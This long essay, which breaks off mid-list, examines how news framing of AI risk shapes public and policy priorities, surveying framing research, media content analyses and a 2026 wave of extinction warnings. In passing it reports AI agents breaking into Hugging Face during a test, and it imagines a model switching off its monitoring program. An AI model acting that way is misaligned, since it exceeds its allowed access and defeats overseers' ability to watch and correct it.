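# How news framing of AI risk shapes public and policymaker priorities

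## Frames, agendas and what it means to set a priority

Journalists frame an issue by choosing which parts of it to put first, whom to hold responsible and what remedy to suggest. Some articles about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as a possible cause of human extinction, while others cover damage that is already happening, such as job losses or fraud with cloned voices. Some reporters describe the technology's abilities as greater or nearer than the evidence shows, and others treat the warnings as advertising by the companies that issue them.

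Communication researchers, psychologists and political scientists have studied since the 1970s how such choices affect an audience, mostly on subjects other than AI. Their work bears on AI policy because public concern may influence how governments use their limited time. However, an article can change one thing about a reader without changing another. For example, a story may make someone more afraid of AI, but they may still vote based on the cost of rent.

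### What a frame is

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a much-cited definition. To frame an issue is to select certain aspects of it and make them "more salient" than the rest, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. It presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not include all four.

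Suppose an AI company releases a new model, and its chief executive warns the same day that later models might escape human control. Three reporters could frame this story differently without writing an inaccurate sentence. One leads with the warning, using an existential-threat frame in which the problem is loss of control, the cause is a race between companies, and the remedy might be an international limit on training. Another leads with the call-centre workers the new model will replace, using a present-harm frame in which the problem is unemployment and the remedy is perhaps retraining. The third notes that the company is about to sell shares and treats the warning as a boast about the product. In this marketing frame, the implied remedy is to discount what chief executives claim.

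Frames have much of their effect through what they leave out. Entman describes how, before the Gulf War of 1991, American news presented the public with two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Because politicians did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, journalists did not treat it as news. Few people came to favour an option they seldom heard about, so politicians felt no pressure to raise it.

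A frame in an article may have no effect on its readers. People interpret news through ideas they already hold, and Entman points out that they can notice a single passing mention that fits those ideas and miss a heavily stressed point that does not. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes "frames in communication", which are properties of what a speaker says, from "frames in thought", which are a person's own view of what matters in a situation. A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication shapes a frame in thought. Counting alarming headlines about AI measures only frames in communication.

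### Different words or different considerations

The best-known framing experiment has nothing to do with news. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
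- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

A second group of 155 read the same story with different options:

- Under Programme C, 400 people die.
- Under Programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

Programmes A and C are the same, since if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with only 22% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved seems to count for less than the one before, so a certain 200 feels worth more than a one-third chance of 600. Likewise, the step from 400 deaths to 600 feels smaller than the step from none to 200, so people will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

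Druckman distinguishes equivalency framing effects, in which people's preferences change between logically equivalent descriptions, from emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses one relevant consideration over another. In one of his examples of emphasis framing, people tend to support more government spending on the poor when the question presents it as a chance for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question presents it as a cause of higher taxes. Both considerations are real, but they are different, so the two versions of the question are not logically equivalent.

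The three articles about the AI company differ in emphasis, as does nearly all the political framing that researchers study. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, cite a count of 372 political framing experiments, of which only 10% used equivalent wordings. The fifty-point swing in the disease problem is therefore a poor guide to how much a newspaper's framing can change opinion. The students chose between two options for an invented disease, with no other information and no earlier opinion about it.

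### Agenda-setting and priming

Framing is how journalists present an issue, while agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of coverage has on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study of agenda-setting in 1972. They compared the issues that the news media covered most during the 1968 presidential campaign with the issues that uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought most important, and found that the two lists matched closely.

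Many researchers copied the design. McCombs reports in a later review that most comparisons of the two rankings give a correlation of +0.50 or better, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across the 1960s, the correlation between news-magazine coverage and Americans' answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem was +0.78. McCombs reads these figures as evidence of substantial influence, but correlations alone do not establish that, because editors may be following their readers. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, from 1982, lists the direction of cause among the points still in dispute a decade after Chapel Hill, and it took experiments to make progress on it.

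Priming is a further step, defined as "changes in the standards that people use to make political evaluations". *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) takes this definition from Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder. Heavy coverage of an issue makes it come to mind easily, and people then use whatever comes to mind when they judge a leader.

The invented AI story separates the three effects:

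- **Agenda-setting.** Newspapers run the story on the front page for two weeks, and more readers name AI when a pollster asks what problems the country faces. A single report on an inside page would have done much less.
- **Priming.** The same readers, when someone asks whether the president is doing a good job, now give weight to what the president has done about AI.
- **Framing.** Readers of the first article think of AI as a problem of control, readers of the second as a problem of jobs. They may be equally concerned and still want different laws.

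Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. They suspect that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, while a frame probably works only on people who pay attention to the story. McCombs has argued against so sharp a division. He treats framing as "second-level agenda setting", in which coverage makes particular aspects of an issue prominent in the same way that it makes whole issues prominent. Scheufele (2000) replied that the theories start from different premises and that merging them for tidiness gains nothing.

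Distinguishing framing from agenda-setting is useful in studying coverage of AI because the two can have opposite effects. An article that dismisses an extinction warning as a sales pitch may persuade readers that the danger is small while helping to keep their attention on AI.

### What coverage could change

Researchers who write that coverage "affects public opinion" may be referring to any of several outcomes. Six matter for AI risk, and surveys measure each with a different kind of question.

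| Outcome | What it records | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether a person has heard of the issue | How much have you heard about risks from AI? |
| Risk perception | How likely and how serious a person judges a harm to be | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe? |
| Worry | How the person feels about it | How worried are you about AI? |
| Trust | Whether the person relies on a company, regulator or scientist to be honest and competent | How much do you trust AI companies to make their products safe? |
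| Policy support | Whether the person favours a given measure when asked about it | Would you favour a law that requires safety tests? |
| Priority | How high the issue ranks against all others when the person votes, or when a lawmaker allots time | What is the most important problem facing the country? |

The answers are listed roughly in order of how much they commit a person to, from least to most. A person can be high on one and low on the next, so one does not necessarily lead to another.

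Someone who has heard the extinction warning many times may still think it silly, a combination of high awareness and low risk perception that one would expect from a marketing frame. Risk perception is a judgement and can exist without the feeling of worry. A person may judge a catastrophe fairly likely but feel little about it, because it seems far off or impossible to prevent. Trust is also distinct from worry. Two equally worried people may disagree about whether a government agency could handle the problem, and the one who doubts it may oppose a new agency for that reason. A person with no worries about AI may still favour compulsory safety tests because testing sounds sensible.

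The widest gap is probably between supporting a policy and making it a priority. A survey respondent can favour a safety law, a tax cut, more police and cleaner rivers all at once, because supporting one doesn't mean giving up another. Setting priorities means ranking them, so AI can move up only if something else moves down, and that may be the respondent's rent or medical bills. Most people can therefore support AI regulation in a poll while almost nobody bases their vote on it.

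Sahn and colleagues found, on subjects other than AI, that negative wording raised anger, worry and the perceived seriousness of a problem more than it raised the priority people thought the government should give it. In January 2020 they surveyed 3,510 American adults about drinking water, ocean debris, high-school completion and distance from hospitals. About half of the respondents read a fact about one of these problems, worded either negatively (20% of Americans live too far from a hospital for adequate emergency care) or positively (80% live close enough). On scales from 1 to 7, the negative wording raised anger by 0.67 points, seriousness by 0.48, worry by 0.47 and government priority by 0.28.

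The other respondents read the same kind of fact, followed by a proposal to improve matters at a price of $10 billion a year. The researchers worded both the problem and the proposal in either negative or positive terms. Approval of the policy, willingness to sign a petition and willingness to volunteer hardly differed between the two wordings. The largest gap on any issue was 0.24 points, and no gap was statistically significant. Different respondents had rated their anger and worry, so the study does not follow any individual from concern to indifference. Sahn and colleagues do not claim to know why the effect vanished. Perhaps respondents who have a price and a list of measures to weigh pay less attention to how the problem was worded.

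Respondents in that study rated how much priority a single problem deserved without ranking it against others, so they could give every problem the top rating. If a frame changes that rating less than it changes anger, it may well change a ranking even less, although the study did not test this.

### What a survey experiment isolates

Most of the evidence on framing comes from survey experiments like this one. Researchers divide respondents into groups at random, give each group a different version of a text, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and earlier views, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. An ordinary poll cannot establish cause, since people who read many alarming stories about AI may have sought them out because they were already alarmed.

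The comparison between groups in an experiment is also more reliable than any single percentage, because both groups answer the same questionnaire. Druckman recalls an old poll in which only 36% of Americans agreed that the United States should let communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. The share was 73% when pollsters first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. A headline figure on support for AI regulation may depend just as heavily on the question before it.

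Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect, written *d*. They take the difference between two groups' averages and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. If people rate their worry about AI from 1 to 7, the standard deviation is 1.5, and an article has an effect of *d* = 0.1, the article raises the average rating by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 points.

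An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is easier to judge as a share of people. The calculation assumes that answers follow a normal curve and that half of the people who did not read the article are above some threshold, such as the level of worry at which they would write to a politician. Shifting the whole curve up by a tenth of a standard deviation would put about 54% above that threshold. By the same arithmetic, the anger effect that Sahn and colleagues found (*d* = 0.36) would raise the share from 50% to about 64%, and their effect on government priority (*d* = 0.16) would raise it to about 56%.

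The effect depends heavily on how many people already stand above the threshold. If only 10% do, *d* = 0.1 raises the share to about 12%. Naming AI as the country's most important problem is a high threshold like this, so an article that visibly shifts average worry might lead very few more people to put AI first.

A survey experiment also leaves out most of what makes news consumption what it is.

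- **Repetition.** The respondent reads one text once and answers within minutes. Real readers meet the same frame for months, and its effect could build up or wear off.
- **Choice.** The researchers hand over the article. Outside the experiment, many of the people whom it would have moved never open it.
- **Rival messages.** The respondent usually sees one frame alone. In ordinary news the frames arrive together. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to a study that Scheufele and Tewksbury describe, Americans did not simply adopt either the "war" frame or the "crime" frame from the news. They combined parts of both in various ways.

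A single exposure in a survey experiment may understate the effect of a long campaign of coverage, while requiring people to read an article without competing messages probably overstates the effect of that article. The effect of the news could therefore be larger or smaller than a survey effect of *d* = 0.1.

### Frame or information?

Suppose the article that led with the chief executive's warning also reported that the new model switched off a monitoring program in the company's own tests, a fact the other two articles left out. If its readers end up more concerned than readers of the others, they may have responded to the frame, or they may have learned something from the added fact.

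Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue in *The End of Framing as we Know it* (2016) that a comparison like this does not usefully test framing. The two groups received different content, so the result may reflect only the persuasive force of the extra fact. They blame definitions such as Entman's, under which almost any difference between two messages can count as a difference of frame, and they want researchers to drop the general word "framing" and return to comparing equivalent wordings. The objection has force, because if every choice of content counts as a frame, the finding that frames matter shows only that people respond to what they read.

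The strict definition has problems too. Editors rarely choose between two logically equivalent sentences. They choose which facts to run, and a theory that excludes this choice excludes most of what people want to know about news. Logically equivalent wordings can also convey different information. Sahn and colleagues describe an argument that speakers tend to mention a team's win rate when it is playing well and its loss rate when it is playing badly, so a listener who hears the loss rate can reasonably infer that the team is playing badly. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of framing in general, as "a sensible response to messages that communicate different information". Sahn and colleagues answer that such inferences may be sensible and still be wrong, because one wording implies a good baseline and the other a bad one, and both cannot be true.

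One way to distinguish a frame from new information is to ask whether the article would still influence someone who already knew all its facts. A new fact changes what readers believe to be true, while a frame changes which beliefs they apply to a question. Scheufele and Tewksbury give the example of a story that presents unemployment as the thing to consider when deciding whether taxes should go up or down. A reader may already know everything in the story about both subjects and still judge taxes differently afterward, because the connection is new.

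Researchers can build that test into an experiment by giving a random half of the respondents a neutral note about the switched-off monitoring program. Within each half, some respondents read an article that leads with loss of control and others read one that leads with jobs. Neither article mentions the program. If the choice of lead changes answers among respondents who were all told about the program, emphasis has an effect separate from that of the information. Comparing respondents who got the note with those who did not shows the effect of the information.

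News coverage usually delivers new facts and a frame together, and an experiment that compares two complete articles measures their combined effect. That is the right quantity for estimating how a month of extinction stories affects the public. It probably overstates how much an editor or campaigner could raise concern by putting a new headline on facts that readers already have.

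## How the news frames AI risk

Coverage of AI risk mostly falls into five frames: existential threat, present harm, marketing, hype and race. The hype frame exaggerates what AI can do or how soon it will do it. The race frame presents AI as a contest between the United States and China in which coming second is the worst outcome.

One event can fit all five frames. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity test, according to an investigation that the evaluation group METR published that August. The opening sentences below are invented, but a reporter could have written any of them.

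| Frame | Invented opening sentence | Implied cause | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | "AI agents attacked a company this month without any human telling them to, and researchers fear that later ones will be impossible to stop." | Companies are building systems that they cannot control | Slow or halt development, if possible by international agreement |
| Present harm | "Hugging Face has become the latest company to suffer a break-in by AI, this time by software that OpenAI was testing." | OpenAI tested carelessly | Make developers pay for damage and enforce security law |
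| Hype | "OpenAI's agents can now out-hack any human, and within months no computer on Earth will be safe from them." | The technology advances by itself | Adapt quickly and buy AI defences |
| Marketing | "OpenAI admits that its agents are dangerously good at hacking, which is also the best advertisement they have ever had." | A company wants to impress customers and investors | Discount what the company claims and ask for independent evidence |
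| Race with China | "American AI agents broke into a company without orders this month, and Chinese ones may soon do it under orders." | Rival states are competing for the same power | Keep the American lead and strengthen defences |

Only the hype opening has to go beyond the evidence, so anyone who sorts articles into these frames needs to know what AI could do when the reporter wrote. A sentence that was hype in July may be accurate a year later. An extinction story can also be hype, for example if the reporter gives a date that no evidence supports.

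Who has to act depends on the cause the story implies. A court can deal with careless testing under existing law. If nobody can control the systems, a court in one country is not enough, and readers may look to governments for a treaty. The race opening presents the same break-in as a reason to speed up, so it competes most directly with the existential-threat opening, although a writer can use both at once.

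### How often the frames appear

Extinction was a minor theme in AI news until at least late 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that reported a negative impact of AI, summarise each impact and sort it into a category. Of the 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative impact, these shares touched on each category (an article could fall into several):

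- Societal risks: 50.6%, mainly economic harm (25.3%) and deception or manipulation (18.5%)
- Legal and rights-related risks: 32.9%, mainly privacy and discrimination
- Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health: 14.2%
- Content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes and child abuse material: 8.3%
- Existential risks: 7.2%
- Environmental risks: 1.9%

About 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the collection, raised an existential risk. The other categories include predicted harms as well as present ones because they sort impacts by type, not by date. For example, a prediction that AI will take jobs counts as economic harm.

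GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 impacts scored 0.60 across all categories when checked against the researchers' own, where 1 is perfect. Allaham and his co-authors therefore reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had found. Because of its errors, small differences between categories mean little, but misclassification probably can't explain the gap between 50.6% and 7.2%. A larger problem is that the researchers could read only articles outside paywalls, which leaves out much of the elite press.

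The share of articles that raised existential risks varied somewhat by region and by outlets' political leaning. It was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. It was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones.

American outlets on the right and left often disagree about what the danger is even when they cover the same category of risk. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared 7,893 American articles by the political rating of the outlet. Outlets at the right end of the scale reported misuse by malicious actors in 43.1% of their articles, and those at the left end in 36.2%. But the right-leaning outlets wrote about officials making AI "woke", while the left-leaning ones wrote about AI that spreads far-right conspiracy theories. In covering failures of AI systems, right-leaning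 outlets focused on systems powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction, and left-leaning ones on chatbots whose safeguards break easily. A count of "AI safety" stories would therefore mix the existential-threat frame with the present-harm frame.

Coverage also differs between countries. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. AI was the main subject of 8,924 of them. The other 4,000 came up in the same search but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison group. Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to state each article's moral in one sentence, then reduce it to one to three keywords. The researchers classed keywords such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" as cautionary, and keywords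 such as "progress" and "opportunity" as signs of an innovation story.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to have a cautionary keyword. The models also classified more of them as negative, 33.1% compared with 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But North American articles in the comparison group were even more negative, at 40.8%, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% in the other regions. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for differences in tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

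That conclusion is weaker than the figures suggest. According to their appendix, they asked the models how the story presents AI, not how negative the article is overall. An article that presents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for the answer removes much of the difference they wanted to explain. The comparison group is better evidence, but if the models answered the same question there, they were judging how articles that hardly discuss AI present it.

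The cautionary keywords also can't distinguish extinction from present harm, since "risk" could appear in an article about a biased hiring tool or one about rogue superintelligence. The industries mentioned hint at which kind of risk was covered. North American coverage was most negative where politics, media, entertainment and law came up, which is where one would expect stories about deepfakes, elections and copyright. It was more positive on healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance.

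The frames also change over time. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) tracked six frames in 1,116,091 articles from November 2022 to June 2026, using keywords and then a language model to check each match. The monthly score for its "risk and safety" frame peaked at 1.63 in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and had fallen to 0.25 by June 2026. The study included only articles that mentioned governance, and this frame combines existential concerns with ordinary safety problems, so the scores are a rough guide to alarm about AI in general. Still, they suggest that danger was a fairly minor theme in the months before September 2026.

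Each team sorts articles in its own way, which makes the results hard to combine. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes four general categories (conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation) so that researchers can compare studies of different technologies. She applies them to British coverage of big data and of generative AI.

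### Who reporters quote

Before ChatGPT, companies prompted most news stories about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles concerned new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry provided 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia. Reporters often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI, presented it as able to solve public problems and treated it mainly as a private commercial matter. This coverage is close to the hype frame and leaves little room for government to act.

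Academics might have balanced those claims, but few of them appeared often in the news. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a follow-up study of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States, found that a very small group received most of the news mentions.

The tone of leading newspapers has since become more wary. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, found that their coverage was cautious and emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. However, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that most were neutral to positive. The findings may differ because headlines and full articles can differ in tone, as when a neutral headline about a new product sits above an article full of doubts.

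Reporters still rely heavily on people from the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people *The New York Times* quoted in its AI coverage worked in commercial technology. The rest came from government, academia, civil society and elsewhere. The *Times* typically called industry insiders "experts" when the subject was what a technology could do, and cast experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they were arguing. The two analyses counted different things, so comparing this 67% with the British 33% does not show that reliance on industry has grown.

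The sources a reporter chooses strongly influence the frame. An engineer at an AI company can describe what the next model might do, which lends itself to hype or to an extinction warning. A translator who has lost work to AI can describe a present harm, but a reporter covering a product launch has little reason to interview one. *Disappointment or hype?* found that articles were more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools, which gives some support to this explanation. Part of that pattern could instead arise because reporters who plan a favourable piece see no need for a second opinion.

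A few executives receive most of the news coverage. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm Carma, analyzed 12,000 articles from 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, and Elon Musk received 27%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had built his company's public image around safety but received only 4%. In September 2026, however, the other executives discussed a subject he had raised.

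### The wave of September 2026

The coverage began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, a Times of Israel article based on AFP and Reuters reports.

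His colleague Evan Hubinger, who worked on safety at Anthropic, then put the risk that AI could kill all humans over the next decade at more than 10%, according to AFP's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Maxwell's article noted that Hubinger considered the current risks low and that his estimate described a future without proper safeguards. Its headline left out both qualifications, as did that of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

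By the weekend, the story centered on the chief executives. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives an hourly account of Saturday, 12 September. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay urging companies to pace the development of new models. He warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. An hour later, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m.

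In his essay, Amodei used the existential threat as the reason to slow down and the race with China as the limit on how far. He argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, replied that night in the marketing frame. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to obtain rules that suit them. Berkowitz's account of the day includes little about present harms beyond a remark that data centres are unpopular.

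Television took up the story on Monday, 14 September, when NBC's *Today* framed the Hugging Face break-in as part of an existential threat. Savannah Guthrie opened the show with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that leading AI developers were saying "humanity itself is at risk". Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic*, described the break-in and said people should be "extremely worried". Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), an opinion column that quotes the exchange, notes that Guthrie went on to raise the possibility of "apocalyptic outcomes".

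President Donald Trump responded the same day. In a social media post quoted in AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026), he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". He attributed efforts to limit the technology to a "SICK conspiracy". He also said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The next morning, Basu wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump had recast the debate in "starkly personal terms". Trump softened his tone later in the autumn.

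His post gave the evening newscasts a conflict to report. David Muir opened ABC's *World News Tonight* with the president rejecting the warnings "even as three of the top AI rivals agree" that it was time to slow down. The Fox column dates this broadcast to 15 September, but it probably aired on the 14th, because Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, described Muir's introduction at 1:11 a.m. on the 15th. Muir also attributed the 10% estimate to "a former AI researcher", but it came from Hubinger, who had not resigned. The mistake merged Hubinger with the man who had quit, which made the source more dramatic than either man.

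By Wednesday the coverage had turned to disagreement within the industry, as in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Critics had already begun objecting to the coverage. Bonilla, writing for NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center, accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" in a campaign that would help AI companies capture their regulators. He thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves. The Fox column of 19 September complained that the networks were broadcasting "forecasts, not facts".

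The complaint about forecasts has some merit, because a viewer can't tell from "Doomsday warning!" how likely the doomsday is or who disputes it. But any warning about extinction is a forecast, so a rule against forecasts would keep every such warning off the air while there was still time to act. The critics' quotations also don't show how typical these openings were. All the content analyses above stop before September 2026, so the only evidence about the tone of the wave is examples, several of them chosen by people who disliked it.

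Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, published on 24 September, objects to comprehensive AI rules as well as the tone of the debate. He argues that supporters of such rules treat AI as one technology, when it has separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with the dangers in each area. As evidence that this view crosses party lines, he cites Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan's post supports him only in part. She wrote that companies and their chief executives were already liable for dangerous products, but also that the government should pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws".

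## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

On 14 September 2026, the day NBC's *Today* opened with its doomsday warning, two columnists objected that such warnings draw attention away from damage AI is already doing. Ball (2026) made the charge in his headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction gives companies a convenient way to avoid harms they are known to cause.

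Even before ChatGPT's release, researchers interviewing experts for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) heard that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from the pressing issues of the day. One interviewee said that the vivid scenarios in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two well-known writers on superintelligence, make a machine takeover easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

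The distraction argument has four steps:

1. Attention is limited. The public, editors and lawmakers can think about only so many problems at once.
2. Extinction stories take a share of that attention that present harms would otherwise have received.
3. Policy follows attention.
4. Therefore governments neglect present harms.

Any step in the distraction argument can fail while the others hold. For example, if a story about rogue AI replaces a story about football, the victims of biased hiring software lose no coverage. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the extinction risk is real, because warnings may or may not draw attention away from other problems in either case.

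### The case for the argument

The argument's best-known defenders care more about what companies and regulators do than about what the average reader worries about. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made the argument in an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). Two days earlier, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Gebru said that the companies were lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Courts can already rule on faulty products, but rules for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet would take years to write, and the companies would help write them.

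In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender accuse corporate laboratories of publishing poor research that "misdirect[s] regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they ask policymakers to rely on scholarship about documented harms instead. They note that in 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That summer, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender call toothless. Meanwhile, they write, AI was contributing to wrongful arrests and to discrimination in housing and health care, and employers were using management software to underpay workers.

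Some critics object to how extinction stories assign responsibility. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, who had written a paper on language models together, replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Extinction stories usually present a future machine as the culprit, so readers may overlook the companies selling AI systems now.

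*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI, bringing companies investment and weakening calls for regulation. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the point to poorer countries. It argues that wealthy people in the global North are choosing which fears take priority, while misinformation has already done damage in places such as Kenya.

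Lennard bases her case on timing. She writes that the executives issued their warnings just as people of different political views were uniting against data centres and in favour of keeping AI out of classrooms. She doesn't claim to know whether the executives believe what they say, and her argument doesn't depend on it, because a sincere warning can be just as useful to a company.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic suggests that people who hear that AI is overwhelmingly powerful may trust it in war or health care when it is not reliable enough. Extinction warnings would then cause some present harms as well as distract from them.

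These writers show that companies could benefit from extinction talk, but they do not measure whether it draws attention away from present harms. An executive might gain from a warning without regulators losing interest in wage theft. The timing of the September warnings also has other explanations, since they followed a researcher's public resignation and came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

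People also disagree about what counts as a distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, objects to critics who want to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future. If the chance of extinction is close to zero, any time legislators spend on it is wasted. If it is 10% within a decade, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimated, that time is well spent even if another problem has to wait. Two people could therefore agree on how much attention had moved and still disagree about whether that was bad.

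### Does worry run out?

Climate researchers began studying whether people's capacity for concern is limited long before AI researchers did. The psychologist Elke Weber argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Her evidence included a study in which Argentine farmers reported less worry about politics after a seasonal forecast made them more worried about the climate, although the political situation had not changed.

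The recession that began in 2008 seemed to fit the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change*, attributed much of the fall in American concern to economic insecurity. But economic hardship may also lower concern in other ways. People who fear for their jobs, for example, may come to doubt climate science because they dislike the cost of acting on it.

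Covid-19 was a cleaner test, because it was sudden and frightening and had little to do with the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

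In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry did not follow the same pattern. People who were more worried about the pandemic tended to be more worried about climate change as well.

That result supports both sides of the AI dispute. It suggests that reading about extinction won't make people less afraid of losing their jobs to AI. But the distraction argument assumes that attention is limited, and it did turn out to be. If editors and lawmakers act on the issues that get attention, and not on the worries people report when asked, they could neglect present harms that everyone still worries about.

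The comparison may also exaggerate how much extinction warnings compete with present harms for attention. A pandemic and a warming climate are separate subjects, but extinction and biased hiring software are both about AI, so a reader alarmed by one could easily think of the other.

### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument directly. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all:

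- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
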